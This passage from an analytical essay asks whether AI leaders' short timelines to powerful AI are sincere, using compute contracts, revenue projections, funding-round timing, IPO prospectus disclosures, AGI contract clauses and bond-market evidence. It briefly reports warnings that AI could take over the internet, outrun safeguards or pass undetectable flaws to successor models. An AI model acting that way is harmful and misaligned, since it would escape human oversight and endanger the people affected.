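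The reply is weaker for 2029, when the technology would have had more time to arrive and spread. Amodei answered differently for that year, estimating that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this roughly triples every year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. That is the scale of spending Patel had in mind, but the industry would reach it only if building kept tripling for three more years, and nobody had ordered most of that capacity yet.

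Patel guessed that Anthropic alone would reach about 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, at a cost of $100 billion a year. Amodei called such numbers too small. The contracts Anthropic had disclosed by November require average payments of about $116 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, close to Patel's guess. Anthropic will probably sign more, but so far it has not committed to the much larger sums that Patel thought its timeline warranted.

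### Trillions of dollars before 2030

In the same interview, Amodei said he found it hard to imagine that AI would not bring in trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, the industry earns a few hundred billion dollars in 2028, a country of geniuses arrives that year, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions.

This forecast is more confident than the ones it seems to depend on. If there is only an even chance of a country of geniuses by early 2029, and the revenue follows one to five years later, trillions in revenue before 2030 should be less likely than not. Amodei told Patel that existing methods could generate trillions in revenue even if AI still had gaps, such as an inability to learn on the job as people do. That could partly explain his confidence, since the revenue could come before the country of geniuses, but it would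 also weaken his argument that revenue lags behind the technology.

The forecast is also more optimistic than the companies' projections to investors. OpenAI's and Anthropic's projections for 2030 total only about $950 billion. Anthropic's projection of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028 fits Amodei's slowest plausible case. For the two companies to reach a combined $2 trillion by the end of 2029, their current combined run rate of about $131 billion would have to grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. That is roughly their recent pace, but growth slows in their projections to investors.

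Anthropic's revenue projections are lower than Amodei's public forecasts, whereas one would expect them to be higher if the company used his timeline to inflate them. This could be ordinary caution, since investors can check a revenue figure every quarter. The company's financial planners may also give the "country of geniuses" less weight than Amodei does.

### Would the same spending suit a ten-year timeline?

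Patel told Amodei that his plans seemed compatible with the view that AI was ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei said this was not his view. Patel was mostly right about the plans, though. Anthropic's current sales would cover the compute payments due in the next year, and the revenue it projects for 2028 would cover the larger payments after that. A chief executive could have signed the same contracts while expecting a country of geniuses only in 2036, as long as he also expected programmers and office workers to keep buying more AI until then.

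The length of the companies' spending commitments doesn't show whether they are acting on their short timelines either. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and about half of its $895.4 billion of obligations fall due after 2030. A company might make such commitments because it expects a long period of steady growth, but one that expected a country of geniuses in 2028 would also want to secure scarce capacity for the years afterwards, and suppliers often insist on long contracts.

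Anthropic's use of its compute fits short timelines better than the size of its compute orders does. The company spends more on compute for research, training and internal use than on compute for customers. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to build its own successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company with a ten-year timeline would also do research, but it would have less reason to build its business around automating that research soon.

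The amount of safety work at Anthropic fits less well with short timelines. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Someone who took that warning literally might expect a larger share for safety. But safety research also depends on people, and some of it uses little compute, so safety could account for more than 6% of the research effort.

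Amodei published his call to slow frontier AI development in September as well, and ten days later Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. Critics can fairly call this inconsistent, but he had asked the whole industry to slow down, and a company that holds back alone may lose customers without delaying anyone else.

### The case that short timelines pay

A short timeline makes future revenue more valuable today. At a discount rate of 12%, $1 trillion received in three years is worth about 2.2 times as much as $1 trillion received in ten. Investors who believe only a few companies can build powerful AI may also hurry to buy shares in them.

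Several commentators made this argument about *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 article on how much of its work Claude was doing. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it published the article, which also called for the world to be able to pause AI development. The Miami Herald wrote that Anthropic's safety message and its growth "run on the same calendar". The State of Brand, a marketing publication, accepted that the trends were real but called the article partly a pitch, because Anthropic had collected the evidence itself and that evidence made its product look historically valuable. It also thought Anthropic gave up nothing by offering to slow down, since the offer depended on rivals verifiably slowing down too, and nobody can yet verify that.

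Warnings can also attract staff. The State of AI, an industry newsletter, argued that Anthropic's willingness to name AI's dangers sets it apart from competitors and is part of its brand. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has since left, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety.

The third possible gain is influence over policy. Anthropic included its date for powerful AI in its March 2025 submission to the White House, and Amodei has campaigned for limits on chip exports to China. A government is more likely to act on such proposals if it expects powerful AI within two years rather than twenty. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, a 2025 profile, reported that some people in Silicon Valley consider him a "doomer" who wants to control AI and shut out competitors.

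These arguments show that leaders have something to gain from stating short timelines, but not that any of them are lying. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to start AI companies, so founders would have unusually short timelines even if they were all sincere.

### Beliefs that came before the companies

Amodei's belief in rapid progress predates Anthropic. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that clever new methods matter much less than a few basic inputs, such as compute, the quantity and variety of data, and the length of training. He told Patel that he still holds this view. He also said that in 2019, when he first saw language models improve with scale, he gave the idea about a 50% chance of being right.

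Amodei's scaling hypothesis predates Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021, so he didn't invent it to raise money for the company. But OpenAI, where he worked in 2019, also needed money for compute that year. The hypothesis explains why he expects scaling to work, but it contains no date, so it doesn't explain why he expects powerful AI in one to three years.

Shane Legg's forecast of human-level AI in 2028 is better evidence of sincerity because it has a date and has barely changed since 2011. DeepMind was about a year old then, so he had a company to fund, but someone trying to raise money would have had little reason to pick a date 17 years away.

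Former employees of the companies disagree about timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, now expects AI to automate programming around the end of 2027, close to the leaders' dates. Andrej Karpathy, also formerly of OpenAI, said in 2025 that agents would need another decade. If short timelines were only a sales pitch, former employees should stop giving them after leaving. Kokotajlo still gives one, but he now makes his living from AI forecasts, and dramatic forecasts attract more readers.

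Wang and Soni reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Coxon had expressed a similar fear. Coxon no longer gains from Anthropic's sales, and he still called its safety work sincere. However, these views concern danger over ten years, so someone who expected powerful AI in 2033 could also hold them.

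### Do the warnings cost money?

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could hurt its business. The possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect employees, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast, which cited Politico. US President Donald Trump has called the potential harms of AI a "hoax", so a company that keeps warning about them takes some political risk.

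The clearest loss so far came after Anthropic opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, when the US government moved to restrict the company's government business, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. A court ruled largely for Anthropic in August 2026, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up sales for its principles, but it wasn't about timelines, so it doesn't show that stating a short one loses a company business.

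OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, may have made a more relevant sacrifice. According to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, he said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, and called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". The delay leaves OpenAI, which burns $45 billion a year, dependent on private investors. But he also had a commercial reason to wait, since volatile markets were leading other companies to postpone their listings that autumn.

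Investors made Anthropic's listing the largest ever despite warnings of extinction. Either they didn't believe the warnings or they thought the possible profits were worth the risk. Either way, the warnings hurt Anthropic much less than one might have expected.

### Forecasts and funding rounds

If Amodei stated short timelines to raise money, his forecasts might cluster around Anthropic's funding rounds. The table pairs each of his eight forecasts with the nearest funding date in Financial Express's list.

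| Forecasts by Amodei or Anthropic | Nearest funding event |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Amazon commits up to $4 billion, September 2023 |
| October 2024 | Amazon commits another $4 billion, November 2024 |
| January, February and March 2025 | $3.5 billion round, March 2025 |
| January and February 2026 | $30 billion round, February 2026 |
| June 2026 | Confidential filing to go public, June 2026 |

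All eight forecasts fall in the month of a funding event or the two months before it. Anthropic raised money often enough to make this less suspicious, since 18 of the 35 months between August 2023 and June 2026 meet the same condition. If the five groups of forecasts had fallen at random, all of them would have landed in such months about 4% of the time.

Even 4% overstates the evidence, because the two-month limit is arbitrary, the list of forecasts is incomplete, and a new model can lead to both interviews and a funding round. Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs would have suited a sales pitch equally well, but it came in May 2025, outside these periods. His forecasts also didn't get shorter when Anthropic needed more money. He predicted a wait of roughly one to three years both when it was raising $3.5 billion and when it was raising $30 billion.

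### What Anthropic told investors under legal liability

A company can be sued over false or misleading statements in its prospectus, so the document is a useful check on what its leaders say in interviews.

| Subject | Interviews and articles | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | About 50% likely within one to three years | AI that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" |
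| AI that builds its successor | Over 60% likely by the end of 2028 | Central to the business plan, but could outrun Anthropic's safeguards |
| Revenue | Trillions of dollars for the industry before 2030 | Anthropic's growth may slow sharply |
| Danger | AI might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

The definition of powerful AI comes from The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, which described a draft of the prospectus. The draft also describes powerful AI as working with other AI systems, controlling laboratory equipment and robots, and running for weeks with little human help. This is close to Amodei's older definition, so Anthropic did not substitute a less demanding one for investors. But the newspaper's account doesn't include a date for when powerful AI will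 arrive.

Anthropic has left out a date in this way before. In May 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Less than a month later the company filed confidentially to go public. Clark then co-wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which has a chart that dates the same step "20XX?". He had probably not changed his mind in a month. Personal forecasts and official company documents are held to different standards, and readers who see only the interviews get a more definite forecast than the company gives officially.

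The prospectus matches the interviews more closely on AI's contribution to its own research. Anthropic warned that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It added that models that help build later models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These warnings would make little sense if the company thought automated research was decades away.

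Anthropic is much more cautious in the revenue section than Amodei is when he talks of trillions. The company warned that growth may slow. It also disclosed that five customers accounted for roughly a quarter of its sales between January and September 2026, and that many customers can stop spending at any time. The Los Angeles Times columnist found this troubling because the share price depends on continued rapid growth.

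Legal liability discourages promises and encourages warnings. Shareholders can sue if a company omits a risk it knew about, but not if a listed risk never happens. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to include every danger and leave out every date, whatever the company's leaders believed. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies new listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks. Anthropic's list was 93 pages long, though, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX's.

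The prospectus also doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic sells shares by frightening people. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down the danger a good deal in it and tried to sound like a normal company. If talk of catastrophe attracted investors, Anthropic would have had good reason to emphasise it there.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Some contracts have made payments depend on AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI built AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through seven years of announcements.

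OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract worth billions. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition in 2023, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

Under this definition, AGI depended on sales as well as ability. A very popular system of ordinary ability could have counted as AGI, even though one that outperformed every scientist but earned little would not have. The definition is also hard to reconcile with Altman's prediction that AGI would arrive by January 2029, since OpenAI expects to spend more cash than it brings in until 2030. OpenAI could still have argued that a system was *able* to generate $100 billion before it had earned the money, but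 Microsoft would have had good reason to disagree.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the link to AGI six months later. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* says that OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft (2026) published the same terms. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force.

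The old clause was most valuable to OpenAI if AGI was close, because it would have freed the company from Microsoft's claims. OpenAI agreed to give it up, which is slight evidence that it did not expect to use the clause soon. But the panel had already made the clause harder to use, and in return for giving it up OpenAI got access to other clouds and a limit on its payments. A company preparing to go public would also want to remove a clause that might lead to a lawsuit over what AGI means.

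### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI also seemed to depend partly on AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cites a February 2026 report by The Information that Amazon would invest $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI went public or reached an AGI milestone.

Amazon's filings confirm only part of this. GeekWire found two events that would oblige Amazon to buy all its remaining shares: a stock market listing by OpenAI and a "Mandatory Funding Event". The second would give Amazon five business days to pay, but Amazon had blacked out its definition, so it might have been AGI, a revenue target or something else. Mentat's *The $35 billion on five days' notice*, an anonymous article, says Altman denied the reported trigger. The agreement would end if Amazon had not invested the money by December 31, 2028, according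 to the filing text reproduced by Boardroom Alpha.

Amazon didn't wait that long. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion by the end of July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for paying. Either event in the filings would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, so two separate payments suggest that it chose to invest early or that the companies changed the terms. Nobody has claimed that the payments mean OpenAI has reached AGI. OpenAI now has the $35 billion, so the larger funding gap it would have faced without the money no longer applies.

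### What should short timelines do to interest rates?

Bond investors have money at stake but no AI company to promote. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economics researchers Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that bond investors' behaviour offers a test of short timelines. (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect what investors know.) People have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill them or to make them much richer soon, and in the second case they also have more reason to borrow. Either belief should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation.

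A standard formula in economics describes the effect:

r = ρ + δ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and g is the expected growth of consumption. θ measures how much people dislike having far more to spend in some years than in others. With impatience of 1%, no extinction risk, growth of 2% and θ = 1, the rate is 3%. Amodei told Patel that AI might raise economic growth to 10-20% a year. At 15% growth, with the other values unchanged, the rate would be 16%. Extinction risk has a smaller effect at the levels people usually mention. A 10% risk spread over a decade is about 1% a year, which adds one percentage point.

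Investors may think such a boom is possible but not certain, and it might not start at once. The next table shows the real rate on a ten-year loan if growth stays at 2% for three years and then has some chance of jumping to 15%. Impatience and θ are the same as before, and there is no extinction risk.

| Chance of the boom | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 6.5% |
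| 100% | 12.1% |

If bond investors shared Amodei's even odds and his expectations of growth, real interest rates should be several percentage points higher than normal. When Chow and his co-authors published their argument in January 2023, long-term US real rates were between 1% and 2%. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within the next thirty years.

The argument depends on growth expectations raising interest rates, which some economists had doubted. In a later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used surveys from many countries to calculate real rates and found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term rates.

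*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas growing belief in an AI boom should raise them. In the paper's model, the fall means that investors either expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes, good and bad, were less likely. But there were only a few major releases in those two years, and bond yields also react to much other news.

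Short timelines could also fail to raise interest rates even if investors believe in them. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. If the gains go mostly to the owners of AI companies, most people won't have higher future incomes to borrow against. A trader who is sure that rates are too low can lose money for years before other investors agree, or never collect at all if AI causes human extinction.

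Rising rates would be just as hard to interpret, because heavy borrowing raises interest rates even if no lender expects AI to become a "country of geniuses". Saini and Wang reported that bond yields were rising in October 2026, when investors were uneasy about how much companies were borrowing to build data centres.

Bond investors may also be wrong. Few of them specialise in AI, and even specialist forecasters have badly underestimated its progress. Interest rates are also more useful for ruling out a widespread belief in an imminent boom than for measuring a small chance of one. In the table, a 10% chance raises the rate by only 0.6 points, and real yields can move that much within a year for ordinary reasons.
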